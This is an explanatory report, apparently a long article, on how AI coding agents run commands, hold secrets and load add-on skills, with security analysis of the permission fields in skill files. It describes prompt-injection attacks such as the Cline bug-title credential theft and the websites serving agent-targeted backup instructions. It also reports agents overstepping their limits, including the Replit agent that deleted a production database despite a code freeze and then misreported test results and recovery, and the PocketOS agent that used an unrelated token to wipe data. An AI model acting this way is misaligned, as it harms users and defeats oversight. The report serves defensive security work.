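# Declared and actual capabilities of AI agents that run commands and read secrets

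## How an agent comes to run commands and hold secrets

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools, seeing the results and deciding what to do next. Many agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI, now work on their users' own computers, where their tools include the command line. With it they can run programs, change files and send requests over the network. Users extend these agents with add-ons from public catalogues, and each add-on comes with its author's description of what it does. The actions in that description are the add-on's declared capabilities. Once running, an add-on may be able to do much more than its author declared, and in 2026 several research groups set out to measure the difference.

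Most of an agent's access comes from running its commands as ordinary programs under the user's account, rather than from a decision anyone made about the agent. These programs can open the user's files and read the passwords and keys in the user's session.

### One request from start to finish

A programmer opens a terminal in a project folder, starts the agent and asks it to run the tests and fix whatever fails. The application that receives this message is the host. It runs the model and carries out the model's tool calls, and it may ask the user before carrying out a call.

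The host begins by assembling a prompt. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, by the OpenAI engineer Bolin (2026), lists what goes into it for Codex CLI: general instructions, definitions of the available tools, a note of the current folder and shell, and the user's message. Each definition gives a tool's name, a one-line description and the fields to fill in. The shell tool's main field can hold any command, so this one definition covers every program on the machine.

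The model's reply is either a message for the user or a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and fills in its fields. For example, it might name the shell tool and give the command `npm test`. The model cannot run the command itself. Anthropic's *Bash tool*, a guide for developers who build their own hosts, explains that the application runs the command in its own shell and sends back the output. OpenAI's *Local shell* describes the same loop and warns developers to filter the commands or run them in a sandbox, where the operating system or a container limits what a program can reach.

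The host may ask the user for approval before it runs anything. Claude Code does this for most shell commands in its manual mode. Since version 2.1.283, however, terminal sessions have started in auto mode, where a classifier reviews most actions in the background and blocks the ones it rates as risky, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*.

Once the command goes ahead, the host starts a shell, the program that reads commands and launches other programs. According to Anthropic's tool reference, Claude Code runs each command in a separate process and applies the shortcuts and options from the user's startup file.

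The shell and the test program it launches both run under the user's account. Operating systems mostly decide file access by account, so the test program can open the project, the user's other projects, and the files where command-line tools keep their logins. Like the user, it can't open a file that only the administrator may read. Anthropic states the general rule as "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too." In manual mode, Claude Code's own file-reading tool asks for permission before opening something outside the project folder, but a test program can open the same file without asking.

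The test program also receives environment variables. An environment variable is a named piece of text that a session holds and copies to the programs it starts. Some variables hold settings, such as a time limit in milliseconds, and others hold secrets, which are passwords, keys or tokens that give access to an account or system. Anthropic's *Environment variables* lists one that holds the key Claude Code uses to identify itself to Anthropic's service. A user can set a variable by typing a line in the terminal before launching the agent, or add the line to the shell's startup file so that every later session has the variable. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Shell Environment Policy*, says that a developer's environment routinely contains API keys, cloud credentials, database connection strings and session tokens.

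Not all of these arrive on every host. Codex CLI has a setting that controls which variables reach the programs it launches, and OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* shows how to start from an empty set and add back only what a task needs. By default, according to OpenAI's *Sample Configuration* as of May 2026, commands inherit every variable except those with KEY, SECRET or TOKEN in the name. That removes many cloud keys, but because the filter goes by names, it would leave a database address containing a password if the variable were called `DATABASE_URL`. Claude Code has no built-in list of credentials to withhold, according to Anthropic's guide to the Claude Code sandbox. Users have to name the files and variables themselves, or turn on a setting that strips credentials from everything the host launches.

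When the tests finish, the host appends their output to the prompt and queries the model again. The model, which now has the error message, may request a search of the source files, read two of them, propose an edit and run the tests again. Bolin notes that a single turn can include hundreds of tool calls. The loop ends when the model produces a message for the user instead of another call.

Whatever the tests print stays in the conversation. If a failing test prints its configuration, including the database password, the password becomes part of the prompt. According to Bolin, Codex CLI resends the full prompt, which keeps growing, with every new request to the model. Claude Code also writes each result to a plain text file on the user's disk. This is presumably why Anthropic advises developers to redact secrets from command output before returning it. An agent can therefore hold a secret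 in two senses. A program it started may have the password in its environment although the model has never read it, or the password may be in the model's prompt.

### Skills and tool servers

Everything so far came with the host. Add-ons arrive mostly in two formats.

A skill is a folder with an instruction file, SKILL.md, and often scripts, that an agent loads and follows. Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025 and made it an open standard that December, and several dozen products have adopted it, including Codex, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Gemini CLI, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The file has a short header with the skill's name and description, followed by free text in ordinary language. The paper includes a sample skill whose description is that it extracts text and tables from PDFs. Its instructions tell the agent to run a bundled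 script, `extract.py`, allow it to read any PDF in the current folder, and tell it to download any PDF on the network first.

An agent loads a skill in stages, which saves space in the prompt. At startup the prompt contains only the name and description of each skill. If the model judges that a description fits the user's request, the agent reads all of SKILL.md, and then any other files the instructions mention. Scripts, however, are run through the shell, and the prompt receives only what they print, never their source code. A model can therefore follow a skill's instructions exactly and have no information about what the skill's script did besides print its output.

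Installing a skill means copying its folder to a place where the agent looks for it. According to *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026), the skill then works inside the agent's existing session, with that session's shell, files, network and credentials. The supply of skills has grown quickly. The paper cites one count of 15,082 on a marketplace in December 2025 and another of 73,193 on the same marketplace a month later.

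A tool server is a program that offers tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent asked to document some code. The host connects to two servers, one for reading and writing files and one for fetching web pages, and gets a list of tools from each. The model calls these tools much as it calls the shell. It reads the source files, fetches a page about a library the code uses, writes the documentation to a file and reports that it is done.

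Some tool servers run remotely, at a web address. Many others are programs that the host starts on the user's machine, and these inherit the user's account, as the test program did. Bühler and colleagues find that they commonly run without isolation. The host's own limits may not cover them either. According to Bolin, Codex's sandbox covers only the shell tool that comes with Codex, so tool servers need their own guardrails. Claude Code's sandbox for shell commands is off by default, and even when it is on, local tool servers run with the user's full access. Tool servers receive secrets through configuration. OpenAI's sample settings include one field for keys to pass to a local server and another for the variable that holds a remote server's token.

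A tool server is a separate process that performs actions when the model makes one of a fixed list of calls. A skill consists of text and scripts, so the agent has to perform the actions itself through its shell, including running the scripts.

### Least privilege, ambient authority and the confused deputy

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege, under which every program and user should have only the privileges the job requires. A test run has to read the project, write some temporary files and perhaps log in to a test database. It doesn't need the programmer's login to the company's servers, but it can often access it.

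The test program can reach that login through ambient authority, which is access a program has because of who started it, without anyone granting it for the task. When the program tries to open a file, the operating system checks the account it runs under without checking why the file is needed. By contrast, when a user chooses a photograph to upload to a website, the site receives that file but no access to the rest of the folder.

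Ambient authority becomes dangerous when a program takes requests from people who have less access than it does. Norm Hardy's paper *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes a compiler on a commercial time-sharing system that could write in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. The compiler would also write debugging output to any file a user named. One user named the file of billing records, which was in the same directory. The user had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the records. The system did not restrict the compiler's right to the purpose it was granted for. An agent is in the compiler's position whenever it reads text from outsiders. If it wrongly follows a sentence in a bug report as an instruction, which security researchers call prompt injection, a stranger with no account on the machine has used the account of the agent's user.

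Mark Miller's dissertation *Robust Composition* (2006) distinguishes a program's permission, which is what it may do directly, from its authority, which is every effect it can cause, including through other programs. For example, a program might have no network access but be allowed to write to one folder, which a backup service uploads every night. The program has no permission to send files over the network, but it has the authority to do so because the service uploads whatever it writes to that folder.

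For this reason, lists of permissions can be badly misleading. Permission to edit a project's files and permission to run its tests each look modest, but together they come close to authority to run any program, because the tests are files the agent can edit. The list is even more misleading for a skill made only of text, which has no permissions of its own but has authority over whatever the agent will do on its instructions. Pandey and colleagues use "authority" in nearly this sense when they write that installing a skill gives it authority, the standing to direct the agent, but adds no privilege that the session lacked.

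### Four meanings of "capability"

The word "capability" can refer to four different things, and the sample PDF skill is a convenient way to separate them.

The skill's declared capability is what the author's description and header fields mention, in this case extracting text and tables from PDF files. Its inferred capabilities are the actions that its code or instructions give evidence of, whether or not anyone has observed them. These include running a script, reading and writing files, and downloading PDFs that are on the network. The description does not mention downloading, so it understates what the skill can do, even in this harmless textbook example.

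Li and colleagues write A for the set of all actions available to the agent and D for the actions that a skill declares. Nothing in the skill format confines the agent to D, so the skill can also use any action in A that is outside D. The size of A depends on the session. The same SKILL.md runs inside a sandbox on Anthropic's cloud service and, by default, with the user's full local privileges in Claude Code.

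Finally, exercised capability is what an agent does in one run, as shown by a recording of that run. If the user asks for the text of a PDF in the current folder, the recording will show one script run, one file read, one file written and no download.

The only relation among these that always holds is that exercised actions fall within what the session could reach during that run. Otherwise, any of the sets can contain something that another lacks. A skill may contain a download step but run where there is no network. Its author may list a tool that the skill never uses. The model may improvise a command that appears in none of the skill's files, so even a thorough reading of the folder can miss actions that show up in a run. A run on one request, in turn, doesn't show what a different request would have triggered. None of the four is evidence of bad intent, as Pandey and colleagues insist,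 and they score malice separately.

### Where a permission can stand, and what binds

A permission for an agent or its add-ons can stand in five places.

| Place | Example | What it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Author's text | A description that mentions only PDF extraction | Nothing by itself |
| Host settings | A rule that blocks a command; a filter on environment variables | Which calls the host makes and what it passes along |
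| User approval | A "yes" or "no" to one command | Whether that call starts |
| Operating-system limits | The account's file rights; a sandbox | The running program and any program it starts |
| Scope of the credential | A token that is good only for reading documents | Requests that use the credential, at the service that receives them |

An author's declaration limits an add-on only if another program enforces it. In 2023 and 2024, each ChatGPT plugin came with a list of typed requests. The model could issue only those requests, and the plugin's code ran on its provider's servers. Li and colleagues know of no other widely deployed add-on format for language models whose declaration set a limit in this way. The skill format has an optional field for tools, but it only lets the listed tools run without a permission prompt and doesn't restrict the use of others.

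Host settings and user approvals mostly take effect before a command starts. Refusing a command prevents its effects, but approving one gives much less control over what it does. Anthropic explains that Claude Code's permission decisions rest on the text of the command and, in auto mode, on a classifier's judgement of it, whereas the operating system's limits apply to the running process and hold "even if an allowed command does more than its name suggests". For example, the command `npm test` has the same name whatever the tests contain. Anthropic's guide for developers includes a sample filter that allows only listed commands, and describes it as a tripwire for obvious mistakes, with isolation as the real control. Among host settings, the filter on environment variables is an exception because it still has an effect while the command runs. A program cannot read a variable it never received,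 although the same secret may still be in a file the program can open.

The service that accepts a credential enforces its scope. It will reject an attempt to delete a document with a read-only token, regardless of the skill's description or the user's approval. The limit still applies if a thief copies the token to another machine, though the thief can then read everything the token gives access to.

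## Why commands, secrets and network access are riskier together

A program can leak private data, such as a password, only if it can both read the data and send it out of the machine. An agent on a programmer's laptop usually has both abilities and a shell with which to combine them.

### What a shell adds

Lists of permissions often show "run commands" as one item beside "read files" and "use the network", although commands can do both. Withholding another tool therefore achieves little if the model still has a shell. A host might not give the model a tool for deleting databases, but many cloud services accept deletions as web requests, which the model can send from the shell.

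Nobody can review an agent's commands in advance the way an engineer can review a deployment script, which stays the same from one day to the next. The agent's model writes each command after receiving the output of the previous one, and the same request may produce different commands next time.

Secrets spread through the same loop. Any password that a command prints goes to the company that runs the model, as part of the prompt, even if the agent wasn't looking for it. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that could not find its configuration file during a routine code review. It read all of the computer's environment variables instead and leaked live passwords. A programmer looking for a missing setting might well print the same list, but it would stay on the programmer's screen. Once a password is in the prompt,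 removing it from the environment doesn't stop the model from repeating it in a later command or message.

### The lethal trifecta

Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", warns against giving one agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. He calls this combination the "lethal trifecta" (Willison, 2025, *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*). Untrusted content is any text or image that an attacker could have created, such as a web page, an email or a bug report.

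An attacker can steal secrets by putting an instruction in text that the agent reads during an ordinary task. If the model follows it, the agent opens a file of secrets, which the user's account allows, and sends the contents to an address the attacker controls. Every step uses access the agent already had. Without the private data there is nothing to steal, without the untrusted text an outsider cannot start the process, and without the outside connection the secret stays on the machine.

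Agents are vulnerable because the user's request and the sentence on the web page reach the model in one sequence of text, and models can't reliably tell which has authority. Developers can add a warning to the prompt, which makes the model less likely to follow an attacker's instruction, but the attacker can phrase that instruction in endless ways. Willison also doubts products that promise to catch 95% of attacks, because in web security that rate is "very much a failing grade".

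It is hard to block every route by which data can leave. Any tool that can make a web request can carry data to an attacker, even if its purpose is to load an image, and so can a link that the user clicks. A single tool can also supply all three parts of the trifecta. For example, GitHub's official tool server could read public bug reports, which anyone can file, access private projects, and publish proposed changes.

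Willison lists 17 products in which researchers had found this kind of weakness by June 2025, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft Copilot. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route the data took out. A vendor can do that for its own product, but no vendor is in charge of the combination when a user combines a shell with tool servers from several authors.

The trifecta describes the conditions for data theft, but destroying data requires fewer of them. An agent with a shell and a credential that permits deletion can wipe a database without reading any text from an attacker. Harm can therefore come from a hostile author, injected text or the agent's own error, and these causes are worth distinguishing.

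### Hostile authors: the ClawHub campaign

OpenClaw, formerly Clawdbot and Moltbot, is an agent that people run on their own machines and connect to their email, calendars and chat accounts. Users install skills from ClawHub, a public registry. In early 2026, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish there, according to *ClawHavoc*, a report by the Chinese security company Antiy.

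Antiy dates the first malicious skill, a supposed trading bot, to 27 January 2026. Four days later, seven accounts uploaded 386 malicious skills, with one account responsible for 354 of them. The security company Koi (2026) disclosed the campaign on 1 February, after checking all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and finding 341 malicious ones.

The skills were advertised as tools that OpenClaw's users were likely to want. Koi counted 111 cryptocurrency tools, such as wallet trackers, 57 utilities for YouTube, 34 bots for the betting site Polymarket and 17 connectors for Gmail and other Google services. Another 29 had names similar to ClawHub's, to catch people who mistyped it. The documentation looked professional and, according to Antiy, was 500 to 700 lines long.

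Nearly all of them had a prerequisites section with instructions to install a helper program, and the helper was malware. On Macs it was Atomic Stealer, which criminals can rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. It steals passwords saved in the browser and the system, the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet, Telegram chats, documents, and the SSH keys that programmers use to log in to other machines. The Windows version could record keystrokes.

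The skill files could look clean. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) describes a skill called "Yahoo Finance" that contained almost no code and that no antivirus engine flagged. The harmful part was a step in the setup instructions.

Most of the campaign therefore relied on people running the helper themselves. Antiy notes that the downloads did not go through OpenClaw, although an agent that read the same setup section might have followed it. The large numbers are better evidence of ClawHub's lack of vetting than of what agents do with their access.

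A few skills exploited that access directly. One, described as a weather assistant, did fetch the weather, but it also read the file where OpenClaw keeps its keys for paid AI services and sent the contents to an outside address. Two Polymarket skills had a working search function with one extra line that gave the attacker remote control of the machine when someone ran a search. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, points out that such a skill needs no conventional exploit, because it acts with the agent's own authority. These skills did what their descriptions said, but the descriptions omitted the malicious behavior.

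Published counts of malicious skills on ClawHub vary widely. The lowest comes from *ClawdPwned*, an audit that rated skills against a standard list of security risks for language-model applications.

| Source | Malicious skills | Skills examined |
|---|---|---|
| Koi, 1 February | 341 | All 2,857 then listed |
| VirusTotal, 2 February | "Hundreds", 314 of them from one account | More than 3,016 |
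| Antiy, 5 February | 1,184 | ClawHub's historical repository |
| Koi, 16 February | 824 | More than 10,700 |
| *ClawdPwned* | 49 "likely malicious" | 2,556 publicly available |

Koi's count of 341 and Antiy's count of 1,184 four days later used different methods, so the rise does not mean that the campaign more than tripled. Koi counted the malicious skills listed at the time of its audit. Antiy counted every malicious package it could find in ClawHub's history, including those ClawHub had already taken down, and attributed them to 12 accounts. It attributed 677 packages to one account, to which VirusTotal traced 314 skills.

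Koi's own total more than doubled by 16 February, but the registry grew faster, so the malicious share fell from about 12% to under 8%. *ClawdPwned* reports a share of about 2%, which may be lower because it used a stricter test for malice or took its sample after a clean-up.

Antiy found 60 malicious packages still online, with 14,285 downloads in total, but the malware ran only if someone who downloaded a package also followed the setup instructions. These numbers therefore don't measure how many victims there were.

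### Injected text

A user who avoids every malicious skill can still lose secrets when an agent reads a web page. In October 2026, researchers at the security company Adversa AI showed that GitHub Copilot CLI could leak a developer's production secrets after reading a single page if it was running without approval prompts (Heaton, 2026, *Your AI coding agent can read everything you can*). GitHub declined to treat this as a vulnerability because the user had chosen to point the agent at untrusted content.

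GitHub is right that the leak came from abilities the user had switched on and needed no broken component. But a coding agent spends much of its time working with text written by other people, including documentation, bug reports and library source code, and it would be of little use without any of that.

The Copilot case was a demonstration, but an attack on the coding tool Cline did real damage, according to AgentWiki. Cline's developers used an AI bot to sort incoming bug reports, and the bot had access to secrets used for building and releasing software. An attacker put an instruction in the title of a report and went on to steal the credentials for publishing Cline's package, and a malicious release followed. The attacker needed no access beyond the ability to file a bug report, and the bot had all three parts of the trifecta.

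Attackers have also begun to plant instructions online for any agent that finds them. According to Abbi Labs' *531 websites served AI coding agents a "backup" file*, Unit 42 reported on 5 December 2026 that 531 websites were serving an identical file aimed at coding agents. The file is written as a skill for making backups, complete with safety advice, and tells the agent to copy a project's entire history to an unidentified server. That history still contains any passwords that a programmer saved in the project and later deleted. Unit 42 doesn't know whether any agent has followed the instructions.

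### The agent's own error

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, was trying out Replit's coding agent. He had declared a code freeze and repeatedly told the agent not to change anything. The agent deleted the live production database anyway, according to the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* entry. It also made up test results and wrongly reported that nobody could restore the data. Lemkin restored it by hand, Fortune (2025) reported.

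Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the deletion was "Unacceptable and should never be possible" in a post that NDTV quotes. The company then began to separate development databases from live ones automatically. Lemkin's freeze was only a written instruction in a conversation, and the agent's connection to the live database had stayed open throughout.

Replit's agent used a connection that the product had set up for it, but an agent at PocketOS used a credential that nobody had meant to give it. PocketOS makes booking software for car-rental firms, and its founder, Crane, recounts the case in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. In April 2026 the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential that did not match.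 It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, and found the token it needed for this in a file unrelated to the task.

PocketOS had created the token for adding and removing web domains, but it gave authority over the company's whole account at Railway, its hosting provider. The agent sent one web request with the token, and Railway's system deleted the production database and the backups in nine seconds. Crane spent the next day helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment records and emails, while drivers arrived at rental desks that had no record of them.

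Railway has confirmed the central facts. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, its employee Abdelwahab writes that the agent found the token on the user's machine and used it to delete a production volume. Crane writes that every Railway token had full powers, whereas Abdelwahab writes that narrower ones existed but that the page for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious. Either way, PocketOS intended the token "for domains only", but the token itself didn't include that limit. The compiler's right in Hardy's story also lacked a limit to its intended use.

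The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists a 30-hour outage and significant data loss. Railway has since recovered the data.

Crane puts a lot of weight on the agent's written "confession", which listed the safety rules it had broken. A model's explanation of its own earlier output is weak evidence of what caused that output. The rules are more informative because, by Crane's account, the agent had a standing instruction not to run destructive commands unless the user asked, and it ran one anyway.

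Other organisations have reported agents using credentials in similar ways. *AI Agents Have Accessed Indian Firms' Systems & Sensitive Data Without Permission* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, said agents under test had used exposed credentials and overly broad cloud permissions to enter live systems at Indian organisations and open confidential records. OpenAI confirmed that its models used publicly exposed credentials to enter four accounts on outside services during a July 2026 evaluation of hacking ability, in which some safeguards were deliberately turned off.

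Developers also measure how often their models overstep. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks from the company's own use of Codex, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. This relative figure doesn't show how many flags remained, and the flags cover misbehaviour in general, not just cases where the agent exceeded its task. The OpenAI system card, the document that reports a model's safety tests, also names evaluation awareness as a limitation. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in real use.

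### The same reach as any other program

Arguably, none of this is specific to agents. Any program a user starts can open the user's files and use the network, and hostile programs have long exploited this. Heaton describes a worm that infected more than 400 packages in npm, the public library of JavaScript code, and stole cloud keys from developers' machines. According to Tom's Hardware's *Malicious OpenClaw 'skill' targets crypto users on ClawHub*, OpenClaw's documentation warns that installing a skill is equivalent to letting its author run code on the machine.

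Amazon gave a similar explanation for an outage in December 2025. An agent running with an engineer's full credentials had deleted a production service, and Amazon's Cost Explorer tool went down for thirteen hours in one of the company's regions in mainland China. Docker, which sells software for isolating programs, quotes Amazon in a blog post as blaming "user error, not AI". Docker argues that this explanation is incomplete because the set-up gave the engineer no chance to step in before the deletion.

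The sceptic is right about reach. The objection holds almost completely for hostile authors, since most of the ClawHub skills used a common trick to deliver ordinary malware. Amazon's verdict is also partly right, because an agent with narrower credentials could not have deleted the service.

The objection is much weaker for injected text and for error, because ordinary programs use very little of the access they have. A text editor could read the user's SSH keys and send them over the network, but its programmers wrote no code for that, and text in an open document won't make it do so. An agent can use any part of the user's access, and which parts it uses depends on the text it reads, some of which comes from strangers. Heaton makes the same distinction, writing that an agent also reads what other people wrote and "can be persuaded by them".

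Abdelwahab, whose company had an interest in calling the PocketOS deletion a customer's mistake, argues that a person who runs a command knows why, while an agent acts on an interpretation of the task that can drift. A script for updating PocketOS's domains could have held the same token for years without deleting anything, because it would have deleted data only if a bug happened to produce a valid deletion request. The agent wrote such a request while solving a different problem. Faults in scripts are also easier to remove. A bug stays in the code for every user until someone reports it and the author fixes it, but an agent's improvised command may never occur in the same form again.

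Railway's API had always carried out deletions immediately, while people who used the website had 48 hours to change their minds. In response to the PocketOS case, Railway applied the same 48-hour period to deletions made through the API.

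## The permission field in skill files

The header of a SKILL.md file can contain one field that looks like a list of permissions. Its name is `allowed-tools`, and Agent Skills' *Specification*, the document that defines the format, gives this example:

`allowed-tools: Bash(git:*) Bash(jq:*) Read`

Bash is the shell tool, and the brackets limit each Bash entry to commands that start with `git` or `jq`, two common command-line programs. Read is the host's tool for opening files. The line only lets the skill use git, jq and file reading without a permission prompt, and every other tool stays available. Someone who finds this line in a skill will probably think it limits the skill to those three.

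### What the field does in Claude Code

The specification defines the entries in the permission field as tools that are "pre-approved to run", marks the field as experimental and warns that support may vary between hosts. It doesn't state how long the approval lasts or what happens to a tool that isn't listed. Soon after its release, Willison (2025) called the whole specification "deliciously tiny" and "quite heavily under-specified".

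Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills* fills these gaps for Claude Code. The approval begins when the user or the model invokes the skill and ends when the user sends the next message, although the skill's instructions stay in the conversation. One of Anthropic's sample skills commits code and lists three git commands. While the approval lasts, the agent can run `git commit` without asking the user for permission. If the agent tries to run the tests, which aren't on the list, Claude Code handles that command as it would without the skill.

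The skill's author writes the list, and nobody else has to approve it. Claude Code has a dialog where users confirm that they trust a project folder, but the field takes effect without that confirmation. A skill in a downloaded project can therefore pre-approve tools during an unattended run in a folder the user has never trusted. The list also applies to commands that Claude Code runs while loading a skill, before the model has read the instructions. Anthropic warns that a skill "can grant itself broad tool access" and advises users to read the lists in a project before starting Claude Code there.

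Users' own settings override the field if they block a command or require a prompt for it. Since version 2.1.282, an organisation can also make Claude Code ignore the field in personal and project skills. *Harnessing Agent Skills* (2026), a study of how hosts handle skills, recommends this general arrangement, in which the host decides by its own policy and treats the field as at most one input. It finds the same kind of pre-approval in GitHub Copilot CLI.

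A short entry can pre-approve a lot. Another of Anthropic's samples, which draws charts, lists only its own script, `render.sh`. As with `npm test`, approving the command doesn't limit what it does once it runs.

Claude Code does have a field that restricts tools, `disallowed-tools`. The host withholds the tools that an author lists there until the user's next message. This can stop a well-meant skill from using a tool by mistake, but it doesn't protect against an author who leaves the field out. The field also isn't part of the standard, so an author who uploads a skill containing it to Anthropic's claude.ai service gets an error.

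### One list, several readings

Even specialists disagree about what the field does. Li and colleagues treat it as a restriction that Claude Code enforces but Anthropic's Agent SDK, a toolkit for building other agents, ignores. They worry that users will rely on the restriction where it has no effect. According to Anthropic's documentation, however, the field restricts nothing in Claude Code either, which implies that the problem is wider. If researchers who study the format mistake a pre-approval for a limit, many users presumably do too.

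Some authors use the field to record what a skill needs. *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026) describes a library of 163 skills for researchers, of which 100 fill in the field. Of these, 99 list file reading, 94 a shell, 92 file writing and 78 editing. The paper treats the lists as the library's statement of the permissions its skills are assumed to have, and cautions that the other 63 skills may also need tools. The lists help someone choosing a host, but in Claude Code they switch off permission prompts, so an author who records that a skill needs a shell also removes the user's chance to refuse its commands.

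Other hosts and catalogues ignore or omit the field. OpenAI's *Agent Skills*, the Codex documentation as of May 2026, doesn't mention it. AgentOps' *Codex Skill API Contract*, a set of notes from an outside project that converts skills for Codex, reports that Codex ignores it. Records in a Google Cloud registry include the standard's other five header fields but not this one.

### No standard way to declare a secret

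The standard's six fields are the skill's name, description, license, compatibility, metadata and `allowed-tools`. None of them gives an author a checkable way to declare that a skill reads a password. The `allowed-tools` field lists tool names, and several tools can reach a secret. Read can open a file of keys, for example, and Bash can print an environment variable. The compatibility field takes up to 500 characters of free text, such as a note that the skill requires internet access. An author could mention an API key there, but Pandey and colleagues point out that software can't match a sentence like that against the code. The standard's validator checks that the header is well formed and follows the naming rules, but doesn't compare it with the scripts.

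Several people have proposed better fields in the standard's public repository. Pandey and colleagues list four such proposals, for declaring credentials, capabilities, environment variables and required permissions. All four were still open on 28 August 2026. The specification included none of them as of late October, and Anthropic's documentation from late November still lists the same six fields.

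The standard's metadata field accepts arbitrary entries, and the ClawHub registry uses it for its own declarations. OpenClaw's *Skill format* defines entries for the environment variables a skill needs, its main credential, the programs it calls and the configuration files it reads. According to OpenClaw, ClawHub's security analysis compares these entries with the code and flags a variable that the code uses but the header omits. The entries list what must be present for the skill to run, but they don't restrict the skill to those variables. Claude Code accepts the metadata field but doesn't act on it.

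A flag from this analysis doesn't decide the outcome. On 27 February, ClawHub's *Openclaw Manager* (2026) rated a deployment helper benign even though its instructions listed required variables and its registry entry listed none. Six days later, ClawHub's *Skill Build Helper* (2026) rated another skill suspicious, partly because its instructions let the agent read environment variables that the skill hadn't declared. The same model, gpt-5-mini, wrote both reviews, each with medium confidence. An undeclared variable is weak evidence of malice, so mixed ratings are reasonable, but they give skill authors only a mild reason to keep their registry entries complete.

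Other projects try to give declarations some force:

- A proposed change to Codex's code, *feat(skills): add permission profiles from openai.yaml metadata*, lets a skill declare network access and the folders it reads and writes. It leaves enforcement to a later change, and OpenAI's documentation from May 2026 doesn't describe the feature.
- Atlassian's *RFC-137-A* would put the permissions in the manifest of the app that supplies a skill's tools, outside SKILL.md.
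- *SkillGuard* (2026), a research design, adds a list of permissions that the host checks before every tool call. If a call needs something the list omits, exceeds a stated constraint or requests a dangerous permission, the user decides. Otherwise it goes ahead.

Under *SkillGuard*, omitting a needed permission from the field would interrupt the user's work, so skill authors would hear about it. But *SkillGuard* checks permissions when the agent calls a tool, and a script that has started can act without making further calls.

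### What 6,309 skills can do

Pandey and colleagues published the most direct test of these lists in October 2026. Between 28 July and 25 August, they scanned 3,947 listings from the marketplace skillsmp and 2,362 from ClawHub, by 2,392 publishers in all. A language model, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 for most listings, read every file in each skill's folder, including the scripts, and recorded the actions for which it found evidence. The researchers then sorted the model's 70 action labels into eleven groups. They also ran nearly all the skills in a sandbox, but the shares below come from the model's reading of the files.

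| Inferred capability | Share of listings |
|---|---|
| Running shell commands | About half |
| Reading files | 35% |
| Writing files | 31% |
| Sending data over the network | 31% |
| Accessing credentials | 13% |
| At least one elevated capability | 70% |

The rows overlap because a shell can do most of what the other rows describe. Each lower row counts skills whose files contain specific evidence of that row's action.

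About 6% of the listings (397) had both credential access and network access, which together can leak a password. More listings (628) had all three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta. This number can be higher because the trifecta includes access to any private data, not only credentials. Both combinations make leaks possible, but the researchers did not observe any.

Most skills with extensive access look legitimate. In the study, 1,621 listings had a high or critical exposure score, which measures how much a skill can access, and only 315 of them were classified as malicious or suspicious. A registry that screens only for hostile skills would approve the other 1,306, but their users would still benefit from an accurate account of what those skills can access.

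### How often the lists match

Of the 6,061 listings with a readable header, only 770, or about one in eight, pre-approve any tools in the permission field. The other 5,291 give users no list to compare with the files.

For the 770 skills, Pandey and colleagues compared the list with the inferred capabilities in five classes of action that both can express. They left out credentials and environment variables, because every skill that used them would have counted as understated. A list understates if it omits a class for which the files give evidence, and overstates if it includes a class for which they give none. Of the lists, 59% understate, 39% overstate and 22% match. The percentages add up to more than 100% because 157 lists both understate and overstate.

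| The list compared with the files | Listings | Effect on prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Omits something | 300 (39%) | The usual prompts remain for what the list omits |
| Includes something unneeded | 147 (19%) | Prompts disappear for tools the skill doesn't need |
| Does both | 157 (20%) | Both effects |
| Matches | 166 (22%) | Prompts disappear for tools the skill does need |

A PDF skill might list only Read while its instructions also tell the agent to download files with a shell command. A reviewer who trusts the list will underestimate what the skill does. The omission doesn't make the session less protected, because a shell command that isn't on the list still needs the user's approval.

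Suppose the skill only reads files but its list includes Bash. Even if its author never intended it to run a command, the agent is approved to use Bash for the whole turn, for any reason. If one of the PDFs contains an injected instruction to run a command, the agent can obey without the prompt that might have stopped it. The researchers therefore single out overstating as the error that changes what a session permits, and they found this error in 304 of the 770 lists.

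The first case has an exception. If the list already pre-approves the download script, the script can access the network without a prompt, even though the list names no network tool. An omission is harmless to the session only when the missing action needs its own tool call.

Lists understate shell commands and network access by a wide margin, and overstate file reading by a similar one. They also overstate agent orchestration, meaning the use of other agents, though less often. Pandey and colleagues suggest that skill authors over-request capabilities they can name concretely and miss diffuse ones. That fits network access, which is often buried in a script and has no single tool name. It fits the shell less well, because Bash is a concrete name that appears in the specification's own example, and 94 of the 100 lists in the scientific library include a shell. Skill authors may also leave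 the shell out because the skill still works and the user merely gets a prompt.

A skill that declares file reading it doesn't use matters in Claude Code, because a blanket approval of Read removes the prompt for files outside the project, including saved logins.

### Why ClawHub's lists are less accurate

Skill authors fill in the field in 17.7% of readable headers on ClawHub and 9.9% on skillsmp. But 88% of ClawHub's lists understate the skill's capabilities, compared with 31% on skillsmp. Pandey and colleagues don't explain this gap, but their figures and ClawHub's format suggest possible causes.

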